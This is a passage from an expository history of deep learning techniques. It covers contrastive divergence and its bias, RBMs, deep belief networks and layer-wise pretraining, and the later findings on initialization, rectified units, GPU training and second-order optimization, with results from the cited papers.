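Contrastive divergence can also fail badly. If the same network has weights of 10, a hidden bias of −10 and visible biases of −5, the states with all three units off and all three on have equal energy, and the free-running network spends about half its time in each. When the data contains only 00, the exact rule would lower both weights strongly, with a bracket of −0.50. But a chain that starts at 00 is still there after one step 99% of the time, so the average bracket for contrastive divergence is only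 −0.003. It therefore barely lowers the weights, and the state with all three units on keeps its low energy even though 11 never appears in the data.

### How wrong is the shortcut?

In *On Contrastive Divergence Learning* (2005), Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton compared the contrastive divergence shortcut with exact learning on networks small enough to allow both. They showed that the two methods generally end at different weights. For a network with two visible units, the methods agree only on a vanishingly small fraction of possible datasets.

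The difference was usually small, though. Across 10,000 random datasets for that network, it was almost always less than 5% of the error that remained after exact learning. In an RBM with six visible and four hidden units, the random starting weights affected the final error much more than the choice of learning rule. The bias was largest when many possible patterns never occurred in the data, which is normal for real data.

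Their remedy was to use the shortcut first and the exact rule last. In a test on nine-pixel patches of handwritten digits, with eight hidden units, 10,000 shortcut updates followed by 1,000 exact ones reached the same error as 10,000 exact updates. They called the combination an order of magnitude faster, assuming that an exact update takes twenty times as long as a shortcut update, but by their own counts the speedup is closer to sevenfold.

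Later theory was less reassuring. Tieleman (2007), in *Some investigations into energy-based models*, proved that the contrastive divergence update is not the gradient of any function, so no single quantity has to fall during training. Sutskever and Tieleman (2010), in *On the Convergence Properties of Contrastive Divergence*, constructed an artificial penalty on the weights that makes training cycle forever. They also proved that for a large class of penalties there is at least one set of weights at which the average update is zero, though training isn't guaranteed to find it.

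To reduce the bias, Tieleman (2008), in *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines using Approximations to the Likelihood Gradient*, used persistent contrastive divergence, which keeps a set of sampling chains, usually a hundred, and never resets them to the data. After each weight change, every chain takes one more step from where it last stopped. The weights change only slightly between updates, so the chains stay close to the model's distribution. Each update takes about as much computation as one of CD-1. In the network with two valleys, a chain that entered the false valley would stay there for many updates, and the rule would lower the weights until the valley disappeared.

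In Tieleman's tests on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, the persistent version produced the best models and the most accurate classification. Samples from a network trained with CD-1 barely looked like digits, though some vaguely resembled a three. Running ten sampling steps per update also beat CD-1, but took about four times as long. The persistent version lost on outlines of horses, where the network was much larger and Tieleman's time limit allowed fewer updates. He guessed that it would win with more time.

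### Digits and films

CD-1 learned useful features long before these improvements. Hinton trained an RBM with 256 visible and 500 hidden units on 8,000 images of digits, which took ten hours on a 500 MHz desktop computer. The hidden units learned strokes and edges that reconstructed the images almost perfectly. Separate models for each digit misclassified 1.1% of 2,750 test images, compared with 5.1% for a simple method that copies the label of the most similar training image. Hinton acknowledged picking the network design that did best on the test images, so the true error rate was probably higher.

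The Netflix Prize was a harder test, for which the film-rental company released about 100 million customer ratings in 2006 and offered a million dollars for predictions 10% more accurate than those of its own system. The leading approach, matrix factorisation, describes each film and each customer by a short list of numbers. In 2007 Ruslan Salakhutdinov, Andriy Mnih and Hinton reported that RBMs slightly outperformed a carefully tuned version of it. They gave each customer an RBM with visible units only for the films that customer had rated, and all the RBMs shared the same weights. A blend of both kinds of model beat Netflix's system by more than 6%.

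In 2012 Netflix engineers wrote that the company was still using both the RBM and its rival. They reported a typical error of 0.899 stars for the RBM and 0.891 for the other method, but blending the two reduced the error to 0.88. The RBM had therefore captured something that its rival missed. This is good evidence that the shortcut worked at a commercial scale, though nobody could run exact training on that data to see how much the bias reduced accuracy.

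### Sampling steps against faster computers

If computers doubled in speed every two years, roughly the pace Hernandez and Brown assumed for later hardware, they became 256 times faster between 1986 and 2002. Doubling every eighteen months would make them about 1,600 times faster. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton's factor of twenty is much smaller than either figure, and a sceptic could conclude that hardware accounted for most of the speedup.

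But their factor applies to an RBM with seventeen units, and it leaves out the extra samples that the exact rule needs to average away its noise. The saving has no upper limit. The three-unit network with two valleys takes about 150 steps on average to cross between them, and doubling its weights and biases raises that to about 22,000. There is also no reliable way to tell when a large network has reached equilibrium, so nobody can say how many steps the shortcut saved on real problems.

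Hinton's ten-hour run would have taken between three and a half months and almost two years on a computer of 1986, which was 256 to 1,600 times slower. He also trained a smaller RBM, with 100 hidden units, on 800 images of the digit 2. This required about a fiftieth of the work per pass through the data, so with the same number of passes it would have taken between two days and two weeks on the 1986 computer. A researcher who knew the learning rule could therefore have trained a small but useful RBM in 1986, the year Smolensky published the harmonium.

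With the old rule, the ten-hour run on the 2002 computer would have lasted about eight days if equilibrium took twenty steps. That is tolerable, but at a thousand steps the run would have lasted more than a year.

These rough estimates assume that running time grows in proportion to the number of weights, images and sampling steps, and they rely on a rule of thumb for the speed of computers. The dates also overstate the hardware's contribution. Hinton submitted his paper in July 2000, and *An Analysis of Contrastive Divergence Learning in Gaussian Boltzmann Machines* (Williams and Agakov, 2002) traces the method to his reports of 1999 and 2000. Over fourteen years, computers would have become only 128 to 650 times faster. For small RBMs, then, what was missing was the learning rule. Training an RBM with hundreds of hidden units on thousands of images in a day required the faster computer,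 and probably the rule too.

### Hard to find, or not looked for?

Neural networks were out of favour for much of the gap, so perhaps the rule was easy to find but hardly anyone was looking. However, Saund still listed Freund and Haussler's version of the harmonium among the rivals to his own model in 1994. Freund and Haussler had the right network and data, and complained that training was slow, but they did not find the shortcut.

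Hinton also missed the rule for years. He and the others best placed to find it were working on other models. In 1988 he and James McClelland published a learning method that cancelled out the effects of running the network briefly, but it lacked a probability model. In 1992 Radford Neal, then at Toronto, kept his sampling chains going between weight changes in a related kind of network, and Tieleman credited him with the idea behind the persistent version. In 1995 Hinton and three colleagues published the wake-sleep algorithm, which trains a different many-layered network by using one set of weights to interpret data and another to generate it. Hinton later said it was about as fast as contrastive divergence.

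Freund and Haussler's failure suggests a further obstacle. They saw sampling as the problem and looked for an exact calculation to replace it. Contrastive divergence instead keeps the sampling but stops before the samples are correct, and it drops an awkward term from its derivation. There was little reason to expect this to work until someone tried it. Hinton's test needed networks of only twelve units, and a computer in 1986 could probably have run a smaller version.

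The idea was hard to find for reasons that had little to do with computing power. Neglect of the field probably made the wait longer, since a busier field would have had more people willing to try a rule that looked wrong. Any estimate of how much longer is a guess, because Freund and Haussler are only one team.

A fast way to train these machines also brought only modest benefits at first. A single RBM learns only one layer of features, and Hinton's digit classifier did considerably worse without a second layer, which he trained on the outputs of the first.

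## How did layer-wise training work, and what did it achieve?

The central step in building a deep belief network is training a second layer on the outputs of the first, as Hinton did in his 2002 digit classifier. In 2006 he and two colleagues explained mathematically why another layer should help, and they added a final stage that adjusts all the layers together. At the time, most researchers believed networks with many layers were too difficult to train.

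### Why deep networks seemed untrainable

At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the derivative by a weight and by the slope of f. The slope of the S-shaped curve at output y is y(1 − y), which is never more than 0.25. In a chain of units with weights of 1, ten such steps shrink the derivative to at most 0.25¹⁰, about a millionth of its original size. The weights in the bottom layers then hardly change, so the upper layers have to learn from the output of layers that are still nearly random.

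Larger weights don't reliably solve this. A weight of 4 would cancel the slope of 0.25, but only while the unit's total stays near zero. If the input is 1, the total is 4, the slope drops to 0.018 and the derivative shrinks to 7% of its size in a single step. Sepp Hochreiter, then a student in Munich, analysed this effect in his 1991 thesis, and researchers now call it the vanishing gradient problem.

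Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006), in *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*, wrote that networks with large starting weights typically settle on poor solutions, while those with small starting weights have tiny gradients in their early layers. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues (2006), in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, also blamed random starting weights. They noted that deep networks had usually done no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and often worse, but that few people had published this because it was a negative result.

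Extra layers also make overfitting easier. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* that the usual remedies, such as penalising large weights or stopping training early, reduce overfitting only by removing much of the network's modelling power.

### The earthquake and the truck

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, wanted a network that could generate images as well as classify them. In a belief net, each layer randomly switches the units in the layer below on or off, with probabilities given by the S-shaped curve, until the bottom layer holds an image. Training such a network poses a further difficulty, because the program has to work out which hidden states probably produced each example.

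They illustrated the problem with a house that suddenly jumps, which could be caused by an earthquake or by a truck hitting it. Each cause has odds of about 1 in 22,000, and either one alone gives the house an even chance of jumping. Once the house has jumped, each cause has a probability of about 50%, but the probability of both is only about 1 in 22,000. Learning that there was an earthquake therefore removes almost all reason to suspect a truck, an effect called explaining away. A program that treated the causes as independent after the jump would put the probability of both at about 25%.

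Two causes have only four combinations, but five hundred hidden units have too many to list. An RBM avoids this problem because its hidden units are independent once the visible units are fixed. Hinton and his colleagues found a way to build a deep network from parts with this property.

### One layer at a time

The method has five steps:

1. Train an RBM on the data with contrastive divergence.
2. Freeze its weights, run every training example through them, and record each hidden unit's probability of being on.
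3. Use these probabilities as the data for another RBM.
4. Repeat until the network has enough layers.
5. Fine-tune the whole network.

The first four steps are "greedy" because they fit each layer's weights to its own data as well as possible, without accounting for later layers. Before fine-tuning, no step needs to pass a derivative through more than one layer, so the gradient cannot vanish.

In the finished network, only the top two layers keep their two-way connections. To generate an image, the program updates those two layers in turn until they are near equilibrium, then makes one pass down to the pixels. To interpret an image, it makes one pass up.

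Fine-tuning is useful because the lower layers were trained before the upper layers existed. Hinton and colleagues gave each connection below the top RBM separate weights for the upward and downward directions. On the way up, the program samples hidden states and adjusts the downward weights so that each layer better reconstructs the one below it. The top RBM then runs for a few steps. On the way down, the program generates a pattern and adjusts the upward weights so that they recover the hidden states that produced it. Most later users instead used ordinary backpropagation on labelled examples.

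### Why another layer can help

An RBM gives each visible pattern v the probability

p(v) = Σₕ p(h) p(v | h)

where p(h) is how often the hidden pattern h occurs when the RBM runs freely, and p(v | h) is the probability that h produces v. If the RBM is imperfect, the hidden patterns it generates by itself differ from those that the data produces. A second RBM can learn the patterns that the data produces. The combined model keeps the old p(v | h) and uses the second RBM to supply a better p(h).

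For example, take an RBM with two visible units, one hidden unit, weights of 1 and no biases, and suppose that half the data is 00 and half is 11. When the RBM generates its own samples, its hidden unit is on 77.6% of the time. When the visible units are set to the data, the hidden unit is on 50% of the time for 00 and 88.1% of the time for 11, an average of 69.0%. Replacing 77.6% with 69.0% raises the probability of 00 from 11.2% to 12.7% and lowers that of 11 from 47.1% to 44.6%. This improves the model, raising the average log probability of the data from −1.47 to −1.43.

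In a large network, nobody can calculate log p(v) directly. Hinton and colleagues used a quantity that can never exceed it, called a variational lower bound:

log p(v) ≥ Σₕ Q(h | v) [log p(h) + log p(v | h)] − Σₕ Q(h | v) log Q(h | v)

Q(h | v) is the probability the frozen weights assign to h when the visible units are set to v. The two sides are equal only if Q is also the correct distribution under the whole model.

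Suppose the second RBM starts as an upside-down copy of the first. The model is then the same as before and Q is correct, so the bound equals the true log probability. Training the second RBM doesn't change Q or p(v | h), so only the term with log p(h) can change. Averaged over the data, that term is the log probability that the second RBM gives to its own training data, which training increases. The bound therefore rises, and the true log probability can't end up below its starting value. In the two-unit example, the bound rises by 0.019 and the true value by 0.037.

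The true value doesn't have to rise at every step, though. If it starts at −100, the bound might rise to −95 and then −94 while the true value rises to −90 and then falls to −93. It is only guaranteed to stay at or above −100.

Hinton and his colleagues reached this argument by treating an RBM as a belief net with infinitely many layers that share the same weights. Each step of sampling back and forth in the RBM corresponds to one more layer. The upper layers create correlations between the hidden units that exactly cancel the explaining away. Adding a second RBM lets the upper layers have different weights from the bottom one. The cancellation is then no longer exact, but the bound still holds.

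In practice, researchers break most of the proof's conditions. The proof assumes the exact learning rule, and Hinton and colleagues acknowledged that using contrastive divergence instead voids the guarantee. The second RBM must also start as a copy of the first, but the second hidden layer of their digit network had 500 units, not the 784 this would have required. Even if every condition were met, the guarantee would apply to the probability of the training data, not the error rate on new digits. The bound was a good reason to try stacking RBMs, but only experiments could show whether stacking them worked.

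### The digit experiment

The network for the MNIST digits had 784 inputs, one for each pixel, followed by hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units. Ten label units, one for each digit, also connected to the top layer. The network had about 1.7 million weights.

Hinton and colleagues trained each layer for 30 passes through 44,000 images, which took a few hours per layer on a 3 GHz processor. At that point the test error was 2.49%. Fine-tuning for 300 passes reduced it to 1.39%, and further training on all 60,000 training images brought it to 1.25%. The whole process took about a week.

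They compared this with other methods on a version of the task in which the program knows nothing about which pixels are neighbours:

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation, hidden layers of 500 and 150, squared error | 2.95% |
| Nearest neighbour, best version | 2.8% |
| Backpropagation, one hidden layer of 800 | 1.53% |
| Backpropagation, hidden layers of 500 and 300 | 1.51% |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% |
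| Deep belief network | 1.25% |

The deep belief network made 125 mistakes on 10,000 test images, and a support vector machine made about 140. Support vector machines, which classify an image by comparing it with selected training examples, were then among the strongest general-purpose methods. The network's lead was smaller than the variation in its own error rate, which ranged from 1.12% to 1.31% when Hinton and his colleagues trained it for six more weeks.

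The backpropagation results also suggest that details of training mattered more than pretraining here. The networks with errors of 2.95% and 1.51% were similar in size, but the better one used a different error function and a carefully chosen penalty on large weights. Its error was 1.44 percentage points lower, more than five times the 0.26 points by which the deep belief network improved on it. But different researchers trained the two backpropagation networks, so other differences may have contributed.

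The deep belief network was not the best digit recogniser of its day. Convolutional networks, which use the positions of the pixels, had already reached error rates of 0.95% with backpropagation alone and 0.4% with extra training images made by distorting the originals. The deep belief network's result was important mainly because a general method had trained a network with three hidden layers.

Unlike a small RBM, this network could not practically have been trained in 1986. Assuming speed doubled every eighteen months to two years, computers became roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times faster between 1986 and 2006. The week of training would have taken between 20 and 200 years on a 1986 computer, and even the layer-by-layer stage would have taken a year or more.

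### Autoencoders, and three conditions for success

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. The numbers in that layer are a short code for the input. Hinton and Salakhutdinov built autoencoders by training a stack of RBMs, adding a mirror image of the stack to turn the code back into data, and fine-tuning the whole network with backpropagation.

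One test used synthetic images of curves, each determined by six numbers. The network reduced an image's 784 pixels to six numbers through layers of 400, 200, 100, 50 and 25 units, then expanded them back into an image. Its average squared error was 1.44. A version of principal components analysis, a standard method that builds each number from a weighted sum of the pixels, had an error of 7.64 when it also used six numbers.

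With 30 numbers per image, the errors on handwritten digits were 3.00 for the autoencoder and 13.87 for standard principal components analysis. The autoencoder's advantage was much smaller on patches of faces, where the errors were 126 and 135. Another autoencoder reduced news stories to ten numbers each and found related stories better than the usual document retrieval method.

In one comparison on images of curves, a deep autoencoder did only slightly better than a shallow one with about the same number of weights, and the advantage disappeared as both got larger. Pretraining made more difference than depth, since without it the deepest network learned only to output the average image.

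Hinton and Salakhutdinov also pretrained a digit classifier with the same hidden layers as the deep belief network. They fine-tuned it with backpropagation and reported an error of 1.2%. They found that the exact weights from pretraining mattered little, as long as the weights were in a good region for fine-tuning to start from.

In their conclusion, they wrote that researchers had known since the 1980s what deep autoencoders needed in order to work well: fast computers, large datasets and starting weights already near a good solution. By 2006, they added, researchers had all three.

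Computer speed and data were not sufficient to train the network on the curves, since it failed without pretraining and succeeded with it on the same data and the same generation of computers. A sceptic can still fairly point out that pretraining supplied only one of the three conditions for success, and that the method's inventors, Hinton and Salakhutdinov, listed fast computers first. They did not vary computer speed or dataset size, so their list doesn't show how much each condition contributed.

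### Did the building block have to be an RBM?

Bengio and colleagues, at the University of Montreal, tested which parts of the method were essential. They had a first report ready by August 2006 and published the conference version in 2007. In one experiment, they replaced each RBM with a small autoencoder with one hidden layer. In another, they used labels to pretrain each layer as the hidden layer of a small classifier, then discarded the classifier's output layer. They fine-tuned every network with backpropagation, compared the networks on MNIST, and repeated the test with only 20 units in the top hidden layer.

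| Network | Test error | With a top hidden layer of 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers, RBM pretraining | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Three hidden layers, autoencoder pretraining | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Three hidden layers, pretraining with labels | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Three hidden layers, no pretraining | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| One hidden layer, no pretraining | 1.9% | 5.0% |

Bengio and colleagues restricted the top layer to 20 units to investigate a puzzling result in the original test. All five networks, even those without pretraining, had made almost no errors on the training images. If pretraining works by making a hard search for weights easier, the networks without it should have fitted those images worse. They suspected that the large top layers were memorising the training images despite poor features from the layers below, which a narrow top layer makes harder. With the restriction, the training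 error of the deep network without pretraining rose from 0.004% to 0.59%, while the pretrained networks stayed at zero. This supports their explanation, though the shallow network was bound to do worse with only 20 hidden units.

Autoencoders worked nearly as well as RBMs, though Bengio and colleagues ran fewer experiments with RBMs because they were slower to train. The important idea in the 2006 method was to train layers one at a time without labels. Since autoencoders could replace RBMs in that role, the age of the RBM is a poor measure of how old the method was.

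This also weakens the idea that deep learning had to wait for contrastive divergence. Researchers were already training autoencoders by backpropagation in the 1980s, so someone could have stacked small ones then without solving the sampling problem that held up RBMs until 2002. The resulting networks would have been much smaller than those of 2006.

Pretraining without labels works best when the structure of the inputs is related to the answer. Images of the same digit look alike, so features that describe the images also help to classify them. Bengio and colleagues tested a less favorable case, predicting next month's return on cotton futures from past returns. A deep belief network with ordinary binary input units had an error of 45.0%, no better than a simple linear classifier. Input units suited to continuous numbers reduced the error to 35.8%, and also using labels to pretrain the first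 layer reduced it to 31.4%. On a dataset about abalone, a kind of shellfish, pretraining made almost no difference.

### Speech

Speech recognition was a more practical test of the method. Most systems combined a hidden Markov model, which represents speech as a sequence of hidden states, with a statistical model of how each state sounds. In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton used a pretrained network in place of the second model. The network took eleven overlapping slices of sound and gave probabilities for 183 states, three for each of 61 phones (the individual sounds of speech). A standard search program then found the most likely sequence.

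They tested it on TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences, using 462 speakers for training and 24 others for the main test. The best network had a phone error rate of 23.0%, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier result they listed. In 2010, *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine* reported a rate of 20.5%, using a more elaborate RBM as the first stage.

By the time Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton published their longer paper, *Acoustic Modeling Using Deep Belief Networks* (2012), a conventional system had reached an error rate of 22.7%, slightly better than the first deep belief network. The paper's new network reached 20.7%, partly because it used less heavily processed sound. The usual features discarded much of the signal, which suited the older statistical models and slower computers.

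Mohamed and colleagues also found that dividing the same number of units among several layers worked better than putting them all in one. Two layers of 1,024 units or four of 512 did better than one of 2,048. Pretraining helped only networks with more than one hidden layer. With a single hidden layer, the error was 24.5% with pretraining and 24.4% without it.

TIMIT is small, but the approach also worked on larger problems. Hinton, Deng and colleagues, writing for research groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, reported good results on five tasks with large vocabularies, sometimes far better than those of the best existing systems. They noted that networks with one hidden layer had achieved some success in speech recognition two decades earlier, but thought the hardware and learning algorithms of that time were inadequate for training deep networks on large amounts of data.

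### Earlier layer-by-layer methods

Training one layer at a time was much older than the deep belief network. Ivakhnenko and Lapa published a method of this kind in 1965. Each unit took two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computed

y = a + bx₁ + cx₂ + dx₁² + ex₂² + fx₁x₂

The program used ordinary regression to choose the six coefficients that brought y as close as possible to the target. It tried many pairs of inputs and kept the units that predicted best on separate data. It then used their outputs as the inputs to the next layer and stopped adding layers when the predictions no longer improved. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers.

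Like the 2006 method, this one freezes each layer and trains the next on its outputs, which avoids vanishing gradients. But it needs labels to train every unit, so it can't learn from unlabelled data. It also has no final stage that adjusts all the layers together. Bengio and colleagues cited two methods from the 1990s that also added layers using labels, including one by Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere.

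In the Montreal test, pretraining with labels gave an error of 2.0% on digits, compared with 1.2% for pretraining with RBMs. Bengio and colleagues suggested that a layer trained only to predict the label may discard information that it can't use but that later layers could have combined. This is only indirect evidence about Ivakhnenko's method, because they used different units and fine-tuned the whole network.

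In 1991, Schmidhuber came closer to the 2006 idea. He worked on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and feed their hidden state back in at each step. Backpropagation through a sequence of 100 items passes through 100 steps, so these networks suffer from vanishing gradients even if they have only one hidden layer.

His solution was a stack of recurrent networks. The lowest learned to predict the next item in the sequence, which required no labels. A correctly predicted item added no new information, so the network passed only the items it failed to predict to the network above. That network learned to predict in the same way, but from a shorter sequence in which events that had been far apart were now close together. A network at the top could then learn a labelled task over far fewer steps.

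Schmidhuber's method trains one level at a time and learns from unlabelled data, the two features that Bengio and colleagues found most valuable, and it came fifteen years before the deep belief network. He therefore has a strong claim to the general idea of unsupervised pretraining. But his method shortens sequences instead of building layers of features for a single image, and it works well only if much of the sequence is predictable. It also has no probability model and no counterpart to the variational bound, although the bound rarely applied to real deep belief networks either.

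If we measure progress by new ideas, layer-wise training therefore dates to 1965 and its unsupervised form to 1991. Schmidhuber soon moved on to a different solution, the LSTM, which he and Hochreiter published in 1997. It is a recurrent network whose units preserve gradients over long sequences, and it needed no pretraining.

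## Was layer-wise pretraining needed at all?

The researchers who invented layer-wise pretraining believed that deep networks had failed because random starting weights left backpropagation stuck in poor solutions, and that pretraining gave it a better starting point. Between 2010 and 2013 several groups tested this by replacing pretraining with something else, and most of the replacements worked. For the sceptic's argument, it matters whether each replacement was a faster computer, more data, or an idea that someone could have had in 1986.

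### What pretraining was doing

*Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010) considered three explanations. Pretraining might simply give the weights a better range of sizes. It might help backpropagation reach a lower training error. Or it might act as a regulariser, leading the network to solutions that do better on new examples without fitting the training examples any better.

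One experiment trained networks with one to five hidden layers on the MNIST digits, using up to 400 random initializations of each architecture. With pretraining, the test error fell steadily as hidden layers were added, up to four. Without it, the error rose beyond two layers, and training failed for networks with five.

To test the first explanation, they recorded how large the pretrained weights were in each layer, then drew new random weights with the same spread of sizes. This kept the sizes but destroyed the learned patterns. With two hidden layers, the test error was 1.77% with ordinary random weights, 1.69% with the redrawn weights and 1.37% with pretraining. The sizes therefore accounted for at most about a fifth of the gain from pretraining, and that part was within the noise.

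The second explanation had some earlier support. When the Montreal group narrowed the top hidden layer to 20 units, networks without pretraining fitted the training images worse than pretrained ones. But that experiment stopped training early, which can leave the training error high. Erhan and colleagues repeated it without stopping early. The pretrained networks then had a higher training error than the networks without pretraining, but still had a lower test error.

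The effect of layer size also supported the regularisation explanation. Pretraining helped networks with large layers, which can easily memorise their training images, but harmed those with small layers, which have little spare capacity. The usual penalties on large weights helped far less.

On this account, pretraining mainly made up for a shortage of labelled examples. But it still helped when networks were trained on an endless supply of distorted digits, where overfitting should hardly matter. Erhan and colleagues suggested that the earliest examples have a lasting influence on the solution training reaches, though later work on a different kind of unit points to a simpler reason.

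### The size of the starting weights

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, looked for what went wrong without pretraining. Suppose each layer has n units, and the program draws every weight independently from a range centred on zero, with variance V (the average squared weight). To find the derivative for a unit, backpropagation adds up n terms, each a weight times a derivative from the layer above, and multiplies the sum by the slope of the unit's function, f′. Positive and negative cross terms cancel on average, so at each layer the average squared derivative changes by a factor of

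n × V × f′²

If this factor is well below 1, derivatives vanish as they pass down the network, and if it is well above 1, they explode. The same factor scales the signals on their way up.

Researchers at the time usually drew weights uniformly from between −1/√n and 1/√n. A range of ±a has a variance V of a²/3, so n × V was 1/3 and the derivatives shrank at every layer. Glorot and Bengio proposed a range of ±√6/√(n₁ + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two layers that the weights connect. If the layers are equally wide, n × V is exactly 1. For layers of 1,000 units, this only widens the range from ±0.032 to ±0.055.

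The difference is large over ten layers. The table compares three types of unit. The older S-shaped curve runs from 0 to 1 and has a slope of at most 0.25. The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, is also S-shaped but runs from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at zero. The ReLU has a slope of 1 when its total is positive and 0 otherwise. With random weights, a ReLU is on about half the time, so its average squared slope is about 1/2. For the older curve and tanh, the calculation assumes that the units' totals stay near zero.

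| Unit | n × V | Factor per layer | Typical derivative after ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped, 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1/48 | 1/255,000,000 |
| ReLU | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/7,776 |
| Tanh | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/243 |
| Tanh | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The factor applies to squared derivatives, so the last column is the square root of its tenth power. The ReLU needs twice the variance to make up for the units that are off. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft published this correction in 2015.

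Glorot and Bengio tested their rule on networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units. One dataset consisted of computer-drawn shapes, with no limit on the number of training images. Another, CIFAR-10, consists of small colour photographs in ten categories.

| Unit and starting range | Shapes | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped, usual range | 82.61% | 2.21% | 57.28% |
| Tanh, usual range | 27.15% | 1.76% | 55.9% |
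| Tanh, new range | 15.60% | 1.64% | 52.92% |

The older logistic unit, whose output runs from 0 to 1, did worst everywhere, and small derivatives at the start are only part of the reason. Early in training, the lower layers turn an image into something close to noise, so backpropagation reduces its effect on the output layer by pushing the top hidden units towards an output of zero. A logistic unit is almost flat there, so derivatives stop passing through it, whereas a tanh unit has its steepest slope at zero. In the five-layer network, the top layer never recovered.

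The new range was purely an idea and requires no extra compute. It seems to contradict Erhan and colleagues, who had found that the sizes of the weights hardly mattered. But they tested networks with only one or two hidden layers, too few for a poor factor to compound much, and they copied sizes from pretrained networks rather than choosing sizes that preserve derivatives. The two studies agree reasonably well on MNIST, where images are limited and the new range removed only 0.12 points of error. It removed 11.55 points on the shapes, where data was not limited.

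### Rectified units

Good starting weights keep the derivatives usable only at the beginning of training. As training enlarges the weights, the totals grow and S-shaped units flatten out. A tanh unit with a total of 2 has a slope of 0.07, and ten such units in a row with weights of 1 shrink a derivative to about three trillionths of its size. Ten active ReLUs with the same weights don't shrink it at all, however large their totals. A ReLU that is off blocks the derivative completely, but training still works as long as some units in each layer are on.

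Glorot, Bordes and Bengio's *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011) compared ReLU and tanh networks with and without pretraining. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, photographs of toys on cluttered backgrounds, and a huge collection of distorted handwritten characters. Most of the networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toys | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
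| Training images | 50,000 | 50,000 | 233,000 | 82 million |
| Tanh, no pretraining | 1.57% | 52.62% | 19.29% | 36.46% |
| Tanh, pretraining | 1.16% | 50.79% | 17.66% | 35.89% |
| ReLU, no pretraining | 1.43% | 50.86% | 16.40% | 32.64% |
| ReLU, pretraining | 1.20% | 49.96% | 16.46% | 32.86% |

Glorot and colleagues concluded that pretraining brought ReLU networks almost no improvement. That is a little too strong for MNIST, where pretraining removed about a sixth of the errors. On the two larger datasets, pretraining helped tanh networks but not ReLU networks. This may explain Erhan and colleagues' awkward result on endless digits, since their networks also used S-shaped units. With plenty of data, pretraining was probably compensating for a poor choice of unit.

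The ReLU is another idea that saves compute, because max(0, z) takes less computation than an exponential. Researchers had already used rectified units in recurrent models of the brain in the 1990s, and Glorot and colleagues adopted them partly because real neurons behave in a similar way.

### Distorted digits on a graphics card

The best evidence for the sceptic came from Schmidhuber's institute in Lugano. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether deep networks fail with backpropagation alone or just need more training time. They trained five fully connected networks with two to nine hidden layers and up to 12 million weights. They used a graphics processor (GPU), a chip built for computer games that can do many calculations at once, and it ran backpropagation 40 times faster than an ordinary processor.

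Before each pass through the data, the program rotated, stretched and warped all 60,000 MNIST images, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. The best network had five hidden layers and an error of 0.35%. The previous record, 0.39%, came from a convolutional network with layer-wise pretraining. Training took almost five days on a GPU and would have taken about six months without one. A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues reported an error of 0.31% for a committee of such networks in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011).

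The Lugano group concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". But they had added data as well as compute. An earlier network with a single hidden layer of 800 units had an error rate of 1.53% when trained on the original images, and distorting the training images roughly halved the error of a network that size, to 0.70%. The larger, deeper networks with longer training halved it again, to 0.35%. The effects of data and compute are hard to separate, because using an endless supply of images takes more compute. Distorting the images also relies on knowing that they are pictures, so the 0.35% isn't comparable with the deep belief network's 1.25%.

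Cireşan and colleagues didn't use quite the method of 1986 either. Their units used a stretched version of tanh that LeCun and others had recommended in the 1990s, which has a slope of 1.14 at zero, and they drew their starting weights from between −0.05 and 0.05. In their nine-layer network, with 1,000 units per layer, that makes n × V × f′² about 1.09, close to the value Glorot and Bengio's analysis recommends. Whether by luck or experience, they had avoided the vanishing gradients that kept Erhan and colleagues from training five-layer networks well without pretraining. Their experiment shows that more compute and more data could replace pretraining in a network that already had suitable units and starting weights.

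### Better search methods

Classifying digits is an easy test, because a large network can fit the training labels even if its lower layers learn little. Autoencoders are harder to fit because they must reconstruct the whole image, and Hinton and Salakhutdinov's deepest autoencoder had failed without pretraining.

Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, argued that such networks are still improving rather than stuck, but too slowly for anyone to notice. He compared the error to a long, narrow valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. If the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is 1 across the valley and 0.0001 along it, ordinary gradient descent overshoots and diverges with a step size above 2. With a step size of 1, each step covers only 0.01% of the remaining distance along the floor, so getting halfway takes about 7,000 steps.

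A second-order method divides the slope in each direction by the curvature and would cross this valley in one step. Doing this exactly is impractical for a large network because a million weights have a trillion pairwise curvatures. Martens adapted a technique that, instead of computing them all, calculates the effect of the curvature along one direction at a time. Each calculation takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

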